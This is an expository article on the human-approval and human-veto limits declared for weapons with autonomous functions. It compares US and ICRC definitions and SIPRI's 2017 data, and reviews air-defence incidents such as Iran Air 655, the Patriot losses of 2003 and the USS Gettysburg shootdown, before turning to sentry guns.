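# Self-imposed limits that reserve decisions for humans in fielded weapons with autonomous functions

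## What the machine does and what is reserved for a human

Some weapons can find, track and attack targets that no person chose. The oldest date from the Second World War. In May 1943 the Mk-24 "Fido", an American torpedo dropped from aircraft, went into combat against German submarines. It steered towards the noise of its target using underwater microphones around its middle. In the 1980s two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, introduced automatic modes for raids too large for human crews to handle. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces this history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

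Autonomous functions are tasks that a system performs from sensor data without a human directing each step. Armed forces and manufacturers that rely on them often promise that a person will approve every attack, or will watch and be able to stop it. Such a promise is a declared limit. It reserves a decision for a human, and the system's operator or maker announces it even though no specific treaty requires it. Its value depends on which decision it reserves and what would have to change before the machine made that decision instead, but short announcements rarely specify either.

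### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack a "kill chain", or engagement sequence: detect, track, identify, prioritise, decide, fire, guide, assess. Suppose a brigade receives a report of enemy tanks behind a ridge and launches a small armed drone to find them.

The drone scans the ground with a camera and an infrared sensor. Software marks shapes that might be vehicles (detection) and follows each one as it moves (tracking). People have already decided, among other things, whether to send the drone, where it will search, and for how long.

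The next step is identification. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that target-recognition software has worked on the same principle since the 1970s: it compares sensor data with stored templates. It often identifies a tank by shape and height alone. Before the launch, people define the target profile, which is the set of characteristics that counts as a match. A person watching the video can also reject a match. This check matters because false detections rose sharply in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, and the fielded systems in the study could not tell whether civilians stood near the target. Only one of them, a Samsung sentry robot that had since gone out of service, could recognise raised arms as surrender.

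Say the drone finds two tanks and a fuel truck. Software can rank them by fixed criteria, which again come from people, and an operator may overrule the ranking. The next step is deciding whether to attack, which most readers will have in mind when an army promises "a human decision". The person's part in this step varies widely. The operator may look at one tank on a screen and press a button, or may have approved "the tanks behind the ridge" before take-off and have no further say. In the loosest arrangement, someone approved a search area and a target profile, and the drone attacks whatever fits the profile inside that area.

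Software can time the drone's attack, and onboard terminal guidance keeps it on target during the final dive, even without a radio link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles until a person or machine finds it a target), could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*. A person can call off the dive only while the link works. Afterwards, a surveillance aircraft may photograph the result, and a person decides whether to send a second drone.

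The person who set the area, the time and the profile has made real decisions, even if nobody touches a control after launch. Work suggests sorting the cases by whether the human chooses the target before activating the weapon or activates the weapon and lets it select one.

### Approval, veto and full autonomy

Three labels describe a person's role in an attack. With human approval ("human in the loop"), the system cannot attack until a person consents. With a human veto ("human on the loop"), it attacks unless a person stops it. With full autonomy ("human out of the loop"), it attacks and nobody can intervene.

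If the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or jamming, a system that needs approval does not fire, but a system under a veto does. The two can look alike when conditions are calm, the operator is attentive and the connection is good.

A veto also takes time to use, and some weapons act too quickly to allow one. Work's example is the CBU-105, an American air-dropped dispenser that glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle and attack it. Only seconds pass between release and impact. Supervising each submunition would take 40 operators, and Work thinks it absurd to demand this. He thinks a human must decide to start the attack, but the weapon may then finish it alone, and he reads US policy as making human approval and veto optional at the later steps. The critics he is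 answering want a person to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon at any step.

His argument is strong for a weapon that acts on its own for seconds over a spot that someone has just chosen, but much weaker for one that searches a wide area for longer. His own history describes such a weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search a box of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon's leaders refused to field it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and duration of the search.

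These labels more often describe how a machine is used than the machine itself. Patriot and Aegis can run automatically and then revert quickly to human control, which matters when friendly aircraft enter the airspace. Boulanin and Verbruggen note the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that switch back and forth like this. They also argue that autonomy is a property of functions, and that it makes little sense to apply it to a whole weapon. For example, a pilot approves the launch of a homing missile, but the missile then steers itself, so "human in the loop" is accurate only for the launch.

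The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, show how much a weapon's label can differ from what its hardware can do. The drones can recognise and track targets and, according to Just Security, carry out a whole mission unaided. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", meaning a person who can veto the machine's decision. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which means a person must approve it. If both descriptions are accurate, the same aircraft has been given two of the three labels and could technically qualify for the third.

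### Two definitions, and where they part

Governments and campaigners argue about "autonomous weapons" as though everyone meant the same thing by the term. The two definitions that come up most often in the debate have similar wording.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text drops the adjective but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The class includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose crew can intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Semi-autonomous weapons are a separate category and are meant to engage only the individual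 targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The other definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025. It also covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Signals from the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, trigger the strike when they match a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may not know them in advance. A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. The definition excludes navigation, locking on to a target that a person has already chosen, and decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets to humans.

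Both the ICRC and US definitions clearly class a ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, as an autonomous weapon when it runs in automatic mode against incoming missiles. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems among the autonomous weapons already in use. Under the US definition, the gun is an autonomous weapon supervised by an operator, and it remains one even though the crew can stop it.

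The US classifies the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles to attack, and Work insists that choosing the group is enough. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, the family that includes the CBU-105, as autonomous because no person picks the vehicle that each submunition hits. The disagreement is over how precise a human choice has to be before it counts as choosing a target, not over how the weapon works. A declared limit such as "our operators select all targets" leaves that question open.

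Even the US wording leaves some cases unclear. The Department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a drone swarm against one such formation, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or how it would identify a given tank as part of the original formation.

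An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" those that an operator selected. A weapon able to select targets may still be intended to engage only the operator's choices, so a drone like the Altius could plausibly meet both definitions. If the military doesn't intend a weapon to act autonomously in any mode, the weapon is exempt from the extra review by senior officials, so a declared limit helps determine how much scrutiny it receives.

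A policy's scope matters as much as its wording. The ICRC, for example, treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the US directive excludes them. That exclusion covers CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that was anchored to the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at one without further human action. British doctrine of 2017 narrowed the term further, reserving "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent" and can choose among courses of action. The pattern-matching in present weapons falls far short of that, so a government that uses such a definition can truthfully say it has no autonomous weapons while it fields guns that fire by themselves.

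### What SIPRI counted in 2017

SIPRI's dataset gives a historical baseline for how common these functions were. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded military systems with at least one autonomous function, in service or under development, in twelve countries: China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used open sources such as company websites, defence publications, interviews and YouTube videos, looked for three independent sources per system, and graded the reliability of the information. They left out guided munitions, including cruise missiles, torpedoes and sensor-fused munitions, because mapping those would have required a separate study.

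By April 2017 the dataset included 381 systems. Of these, 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed, and the sources did not show whether the other 11 were armed. Development was complete for 225. Mobility was the most common use of autonomy: 277 systems could steer themselves in some way, often by following coordinates that a person had entered. Targeting was second, with at least 154 systems, followed by intelligence (56) and cooperation with other machines or with troops (55). The remaining use was monitoring the system's own condition.

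In 50 of the 154 systems with targeting functions, the software was a decision aid, and a human kept the decision to attack. Another 49 could attack without a human's direct involvement. These were mainly defences for ships, bases and vehicles against incoming projectiles, and crews generally supervised them. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to be able to find and attack targets alone. For 31 systems, mostly for air defence, it was unclear whether a human kept the decision to attack. The other 24 were surveillance systems with no known armament, which passed target information to somebody else.

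The figure of 49 is best read as a low estimate of how many types of weapon system could attack on their own in 2017. It would be 80 if all 31 doubtful cases could also fire unaided. The study did not claim to be exhaustive even for its twelve countries, and the munitions it left out include some that the ICRC would count as autonomous weapons. The figure counts types of system, not how many copies existed or how often anyone switched on the automatic mode.

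SIPRI's description is also nine years old. The ICRC's more recent description of ordinary practice is fairly close to it. Most autonomous weapons attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost all have an operator who can intervene. But the ICRC also reports that armed forces are loosening limits on where they use these weapons and what they target. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly select and attack targets without operator control. This is one side's account of its enemy's weapon, but if it is right, the mostly defensive use described in 2017 has already changed.

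### A limit is not a legal duty

The law of armed conflict binds whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack, whatever the weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and they must take care to avoid or reduce that harm (precautions). The ICRC holds that these judgements belong to humans, who cannot hand them over to a machine process. Work agrees on this point, writing that only persons can comply with the law of war and answer for it.

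A defence ministry that has declared that a human will approve every strike can withdraw that limit without breaking the rules of distinction or proportionality, but it cannot exempt itself from those rules. Keeping to the limit does not guarantee compliance with them either. An operator who approves every strike, including one on a column of refugees, has respected the limit but may well have broken the law.

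The duties become more demanding as the limit loosens. If an operator approves each tank separately, the legal judgement concerns that tank at that moment. If the brigade's drone may strike anything behind the ridge that fits its profile for the next hour, on the ICRC's reading the commander must judge beforehand that every possible strike in that area and hour would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC doubts that anyone can do this without tight bounds on targets, area and time. It wants states to write such bounds into a treaty, whereas Work would leave the degree of supervision to circumstances. Until states agree on a treaty, the states and companies that make the declarations will largely decide whether to require human approval, allow a human veto or do neither.

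### Five places where a limit can sit

The claim that "a human always approves the strike" can have very different bases. The table lists five and roughly how quickly each could change, judging by who would have to act.

| Where the limit sits | Example | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No circuit connects the recognition software to the trigger | The maker or a capable workshop | Weeks to years, one weapon at a time |
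| Software setting | A mode switch, a search boundary, a library of permitted targets | The operator, for a switch; programmers, for the code behind it | Seconds for a switch, longer for code |
| Operating procedure | Standing orders that the crew confirm each target | A commander | As fast as an order travels |
| State policy | A ministry directive | The government | Usually months, less for an exception |
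| Supplier contract | Terms that forbid certain uses | Supplier and customer together, or a customer who goes elsewhere | As long as it takes to renegotiate or replace the product |

A limit is hardest to remove when it is built into hardware, though outsiders can seldom inspect the hardware. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not tell from open sources whether some recognition software was coupled to an automatic fire control, which determines whether a weapon needs a person. Hardware can also make a promise impossible to keep, because a person cannot veto a distant drone's attack without a radio link. Work recalls that adding one to LOCAAS would have raised its cost and created new weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

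The choice between requiring human approval and allowing only a human veto is often a selectable software mode, which is convenient but also makes the limit easy to change. Before the US fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that programmers can alter it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but the same access would let programmers remove a restriction.

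Some limits depend entirely on the crew, because nothing in the weapon enforces them. The US counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target only after launch. It relies on crews to fire them so that only the chosen target is likely to be in view when the seeker turns on. The crew does choose the target, but only training and tactics make the missile likely to home on it, and a rushed crew can fail to apply them.

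A limit set by contract depends on the supplier and customer continuing to agree. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in open dispute over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. A supplier's terms also cover only its own product, so the limit no longer applies if the customer switches to a substitute.

Formal policy can change quickly. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. But policy can also determine how weapons are designed. In the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon cut off from its operator would not select new targets. A ministry can cancel such a rule with a signature, but weapons already built to it keep the restriction until someone rewrites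 their software or refits them.

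## Air defence and vehicle protection: automatic fire with a human veto

Armies and navies have used the human veto longest in air defence. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences by 2017, and they think the operating principle has not changed since the Mark 56. A radar detects an object, a computer works out where it is going, and a gun or missile engages the object if its movement fits the pattern of an attack.

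The argument for automatic fire is that a missile may arrive before a person can decide what to do. US policy accepts this argument and exempts crew-supervised defences of this kind from the extra review by senior officials. This makes the crew's power to stop the system the main declared limit on each shot, so it matters whether the crew can use it.

### How the systems recognise a threat

Phalanx, a ship's gun used as a last line of defence, has the simplest rules. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. The crew can adjust the speed limits. If several objects qualify, close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first.

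None of these checks identifies the object. Larger systems often add "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Close-in guns seldom have it. IFF can only confirm friends, so an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

Patriot works at much longer range but also relies on path and speed. Its software has to distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles and from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Aegis, on US cruisers and destroyers, combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. It tracks many objects at once and shares this tracking data with other ships.

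Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and uses that prediction to judge whether an interceptor is worth firing. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records a meeting of government and independent experts at which one speaker estimated that Iron Dome stops almost 90% of its targets, and said that it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

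Trophy, also Israeli, protects a single tank or armoured vehicle. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or missile, and if the computer finds that the projectile would hit the vehicle, Trophy fires a spray of small metal balls at it. It can also calculate where the shooter is.

### What the crew decides in each mode

Air-defence systems can either wait for human approval before firing or fire automatically unless a human vetoes it. In the approval mode, an operator can also intervene earlier, for example when the system ranks its targets. In the veto mode, a commander decides when to switch the system on. The table lists the arrangements Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017.

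| System | What it protects | Firing arrangement | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | One ship | Probably a veto as standard | When to activate it, the speed limits, whether to stop it |
| Patriot | An area on land | Approval or veto, depending on the threat and the circumstances | Each launch under approval; activation and any abort under a veto |
| Iron Dome | A town or base | As for Patriot | As for Patriot |
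| Aegis | A ship and those around it | Full automatic only in self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles | Each engagement in other cases; when to allow automatic fire |
| Trophy | One vehicle | Automatic once activated | When to activate it; the crew can override it or shut it down |

The entry for Phalanx is an assumption based on the gun's role as a last resort. Armed forces publish too little about their rules for anyone to compare the systems closely, and some of these arrangements may have changed since 2017.

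In the veto mode, the operator has to notice that something is wrong and intervene before the missile launches, without being asked about each target as in the approval mode. Operators get little practice at this when the system is nearly always right. Much of the human control therefore comes earlier, when people decide where and when the system may fire. C-RAM, an American defence against rockets, artillery and mortar shells, receives the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft while it operates and uses them to calculate the zones in which it will shoot.

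Trophy can hardly be said to have a human veto. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 vehicle-protection systems, all designed to complete the whole engagement alone because there is no time for a person to authorise or supervise a shot. They cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher was at least 400 metres away. A person takes about 300 milliseconds just to press a button on cue. The tank crew can switch Trophy off, but in practice this protects bystanders only from later shots.

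The most important decision with Trophy is when to activate it, given who is near the tank. The US military pioneered such systems but had not fielded one by 2017, partly because explosive countermeasures could injure civilians and friendly soldiers. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties when Israel used it in Gaza in 2014, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one short war. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. This protects people nearby but leaves the vehicle unprotected, a trade-off few armies would accept for a crewed tank.

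### How much time a person has

The time available for a human decision follows from the geometry. A defender first sees a missile at some detection range and must stop it before it reaches the last range at which an interception is still useful. Dividing the distance between the two by the missile's speed gives the total time. The system needs part of that time for its own processing, and a person can have the rest:

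human time = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ target speed − system processing time

Suppose a hypothetical weapon detects a missile at 20 km, needs 10 seconds for processing, and has its last useful chance to intercept at 2 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 18 km between those points in 60 seconds, which leaves a person 50 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, it takes 20 seconds and leaves 10. Tripling the speed cuts the person's time by four-fifths because the processing time stays the same. At 1,800 metres per second, the missile covers the distance in 10 seconds, and processing uses all of them.

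Better equipment can restore some of this time. Against the faster missile, halving the processing time adds 5 seconds, while doubling the detection range to 40 km adds about 22. But radar can't detect a missile below the horizon. If a missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second appears only at 10 km, the operator has about 17 seconds instead of 50.

These figures overstate the time available because they leave out the interceptor's flight to the target and assume only one missile. If ten missiles arrive together at the slower speed, one operator has 5 seconds for each. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once, too many for one person to assess individually.

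An operator may also have much less time for a veto than the formula gives, because an automatic system can fire as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the last useful moment. Britain's Rapier missile system took 6 seconds from detection to launch, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. At that pace, an operator with a theoretical 50 seconds would have only 6 to prevent a launch, unless the system had a built-in delay. After that, the crew would have to abort a missile already in flight.

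It would be natural to expect the worst accidents where time was shortest. In the best-documented disaster, though, the ship had about seven minutes.

### Iran Air 655: accurate data, wrong belief

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what its crew could have seen.

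The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and it was turning hard to keep the other pointed at the boats. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor checking its transponder saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code did not come from the Airbus. The sailor's equipment did not follow the target automatically, and he had left it aimed at the airfield, so it may have picked up a military aircraft there. He announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

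The crew then misread the airliner's height. The tapes show it climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet by the end. A sailor responsible for passing on the air picture reported over the internal circuit that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed him the sailor's report without checking his own console. Others remembered seeing an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The senior officers' shared large screens could not show altitude in real time.

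A medical team suggested that stress had produced "scenario fulfillment", in which people already convinced they are under attack reject readings that don't fit. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

The organisation of the crew used up much of the available time. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, but the captain learned of a possible threat only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, and he was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 nautical miles, but the captain declined. By the time he had to choose, he had less than a minute. The false reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

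Senior officers disagreed over how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was closing on the captain's ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on his combat system's data.

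The failure was mainly human, though the equipment's design contributed. That finding looks sound even though a navy has an interest in finding that its new system worked, because the tapes matched what witnesses on the Sides had seen. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Identifying the type of aircraft remained a human judgement, and no one had claimed that Aegis could do it. The failure was also one of human approval rather than a missed veto, since the captain decided to fire and a sailor pressed the button that authorised it.

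### The Patriot losses of 2003: a crew trained to trust the label

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the system had misclassified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

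The panel found several causes. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries could not reliably combine their radar picture with those of other systems, so a crew might have to rely almost entirely on its own screen. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That training suited the war Patriot was built for, with heavy missile attacks and little time to respond. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably so, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

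Such a ratio can make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 sorties it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. An operator who trusted every label would be right most of the time but would also shoot down friendly aircraft.

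A wrong label also affects how long the crew think they have to decide. They may have time for a radio call or a second look at an aircraft, but if they believe a ballistic missile is falling on them, they will feel they have to act at once and will be less likely to make the checks that could expose the machine's error.

Both the machine and the crew failed here, the machine first. The panel's full report is classified, and the public summary does not make clear whether an operator approved each launch or the system fired under a veto. The difference may have been small in practice, because an operator who has learned to trust the software can approve a launch as readily as he can let one go ahead, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

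The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. The lesson from the Vincennes was nearly the opposite, since its captain would have done better to rely on the ship's Aegis system. A crew can follow both lessons only if it can tell when its data are good.

### USS Gettysburg: a degraded picture and a late order

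On 22 December 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg could not tell that two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets were friendly, and the ship fired a missile at each. It was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, and the jets were returning to the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

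In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier's group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning broadly that sailors did not step in to correct a colleague's mistake. The redacted investigation report, which several news organisations have described, gives more detail on how this happened.

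The cruiser's crew had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown".

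TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty. To them, a missing reply caused by the fault looked like evidence that the jets were hostile. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage that night so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigation also found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The investigation still laid most of the blame on the captain, calling the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". The published accounts attribute the shots to that decision and do not mention an automatic firing mode. A human apparently approved the shots here too, though much of the report remains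 secret.

The case does test a veto after the first launch, when other people could still have stopped the attack. The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, Air Force Times reports. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

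The investigators thought that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet. That seems right as a statement of his duty, but the veto would have been hard to exercise from another ship. He would have had about a minute to learn of the first launch, realise the target was friendly, and get an order through to a crew that believed it was under missile attack.

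Both the equipment and the crew again contributed to the failure. The equipment did not give the crew information that would have identified the jets, and the crew treated the information they did have as reliable. The Navy removed the captain from command a little over a month after the incident. It later spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis software, after finding that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and started 15 training initiatives.

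### Is the human control still real?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, argue that long use of air defence systems has weakened human control. In their view, the machines have gradually taken over finding and classifying targets, so the person formally in charge has less and less basis for disagreeing with them. Human supervision can then become less meaningful over decades even if the promise to provide it stays the same.

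The Patriot losses fit this argument well, since the Army had taught operators to trust software whose mistakes they were supposed to catch. The Gettysburg fits it partly, because its captain had real authority over the shot but could not see that his instruments were misleading him. The Vincennes is a poor fit, because people disregarded accurate data in favour of their own mistaken interpretation. Official investigators have also resisted the decline. After 2003 they asked for more operator control, and after 2024 they criticised the Gettysburg's crew for trusting the technology too much.

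At the ICRC's meeting, a speaker defending C-RAM argued that the commander keeps the decision to attack by choosing when to activate the weapon, supervising it and being able to switch it off. The system searches for a narrow class of objects and fires only inside its engagement zones, and its rounds self-destruct if they miss. A trained crew runs it for limited periods, and lawyers review it periodically. The speaker said there had been no incidents of collateral damage in 11 years.

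Participants asked whether the speed of these weapons left time to intervene. The speaker answered that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. That reduces how often something can go wrong, but it doesn't give the operator more time to intervene when it does. The speaker's argument would be stronger if it relied on the restrictions that people set beforehand instead of the claim that operators can intervene.

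On those terms, the argument is persuasive for C-RAM, Phalanx and Trophy. A mortar shell heading for a base is hard to confuse with an airliner, and an object about to hit a tank within a second is almost certainly a weapon. The main danger is to people near the interception, and a commander can consider that danger before activating the system. But the 11-year record comes from one speaker's report about one system, and it doesn't apply to the others.

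The argument is weaker for Patriot and Aegis, which reach far into airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use. Their target profiles were not narrow enough in 2003 to exclude coalition aircraft. Crew training is the least dependable of the safeguards. It contributed to the failures in 2003, and the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before its mistake with the carrier group it was protecting.

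For such systems, measures that don't depend on someone's judgement in the last few seconds are more promising. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors, agreed routes for friendly aircraft coming home. People can plan these in advance, and software could enforce them. But a corridor protects an aircraft only if the weapon's crew treats it as a reason not to shoot. Iran Air 655 was inside a recognised civilian air corridor 20 miles wide when the Vincennes fired, and the ship's captain took its position three or four miles off the centre line as a sign that it was hostile.

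## Sentry guns and loitering munitions: human approval as a setting

Air defences fire automatically because a missile may arrive before anyone can decide whether to shoot. Operators of a gun that guards a border fence usually have time to decide. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes over half an hour to cover 3 km, and a car at 54 km/h takes more than three minutes. Loitering munitions can usually wait too, because they are designed to circle over an area. Companies have still built guns and munitions that can attack without human approval. Some sell approval as one of several modes, and others only promise it in their brochures.

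### Sentry guns that watch for people

A robotic sentry gun is a turret that detects and tracks people with cameras and can shoot at them. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models in 2017: Samsung's SGR-A1 from South Korea, completed in 2006; Israel's Sentry Tech (2007); and the Super aEgis II (2010) from the South Korean company DODAAM. All three pair ordinary cameras with infrared ones and recognise people mainly by heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can reportedly lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night.

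A sentry gun cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer by heat and movement alone. Extra features help a little. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under a person's clothes. But neither feature identifies civilians, so a gun that fires without human approval is safe for them only if none come near it. If approval is required, somebody at least looks at the person on the screen before the gun fires.

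The Israeli army put Sentry Tech guns along Israel's border with Gaza in 2007. When the sensors detect a person, an operator takes control of the gun and can speak a warning through it. The gun can keep itself aimed, but it fires only when the operator commands it to. Israeli sources have said that approval can take less than two minutes. Someone running at 5 metres per second would need five minutes to cross the roughly 1,500 metres that each gun covers, so waiting for approval puts the army at little disadvantage. Even with this requirement, operators have reportedly shot dozens of people with the guns.

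### The dispute over the SGR-A1

The South Korean government began funding the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2003 because it wanted a robot to take over guard duty along the Demilitarized Zone between South and North Korea. The robot had a light machine gun, a laser rangefinder and voice recognition to check whether an approaching person gave the right access code. Published accounts disagree on whether it could then shoot by itself.

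| Account | Could the gun fire without a person's consent? |
|---|---|
| Researchers at California Polytechnic State University, 2008 | Yes. A soldier could fire it, or the robot could in a fully automatic mode |
| Opponents of autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch | Yes, but a person could veto the shot |
| A Samsung Techwin spokesman, 2010 | No. It could watch automatically but could not fire at what it detected |
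| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Reportedly not. It alerted an operator, who took control |

These accounts may differ because the researchers meant what the design allowed and the spokesman meant the version that Samsung delivered. The company's denial was at least a strong one, because it concerned what the gun could do, and a single film of the gun firing unaided would have disproved it. Boulanin and Verbruggen agree with Samsung, but their source is a 2007 magazine article about the Israeli gun. They also report that each SGR-A1 needed two people, an operator and a commander. That is consistent with a requirement for human approval, but an army could also assign two people to supervise a gun that fires without it.

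Sources disagree even about where the SGR-A1 was deployed. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, South Korea never fielded it in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, but tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq. The newspaper Stars and Stripes, however, reported in a 2010 headline that the robots were "deployed on DMZ". The guns may have stood just outside the zone, which could explain both accounts. South Korea had retired the SGR-A1 by 2017, so a weapon can apparently complete its service life without outsiders learning for certain whether it needed human approval to fire.

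### Super aEgis II: customers ask for safeguards

There is less doubt about the Super aEgis II because its maker, DODAAM, has openly described an automatic mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing a 2015 BBC article, report that DODAAM first designed the gun to carry out the whole engagement alone, including a spoken challenge and warning. Prospective customers worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards.

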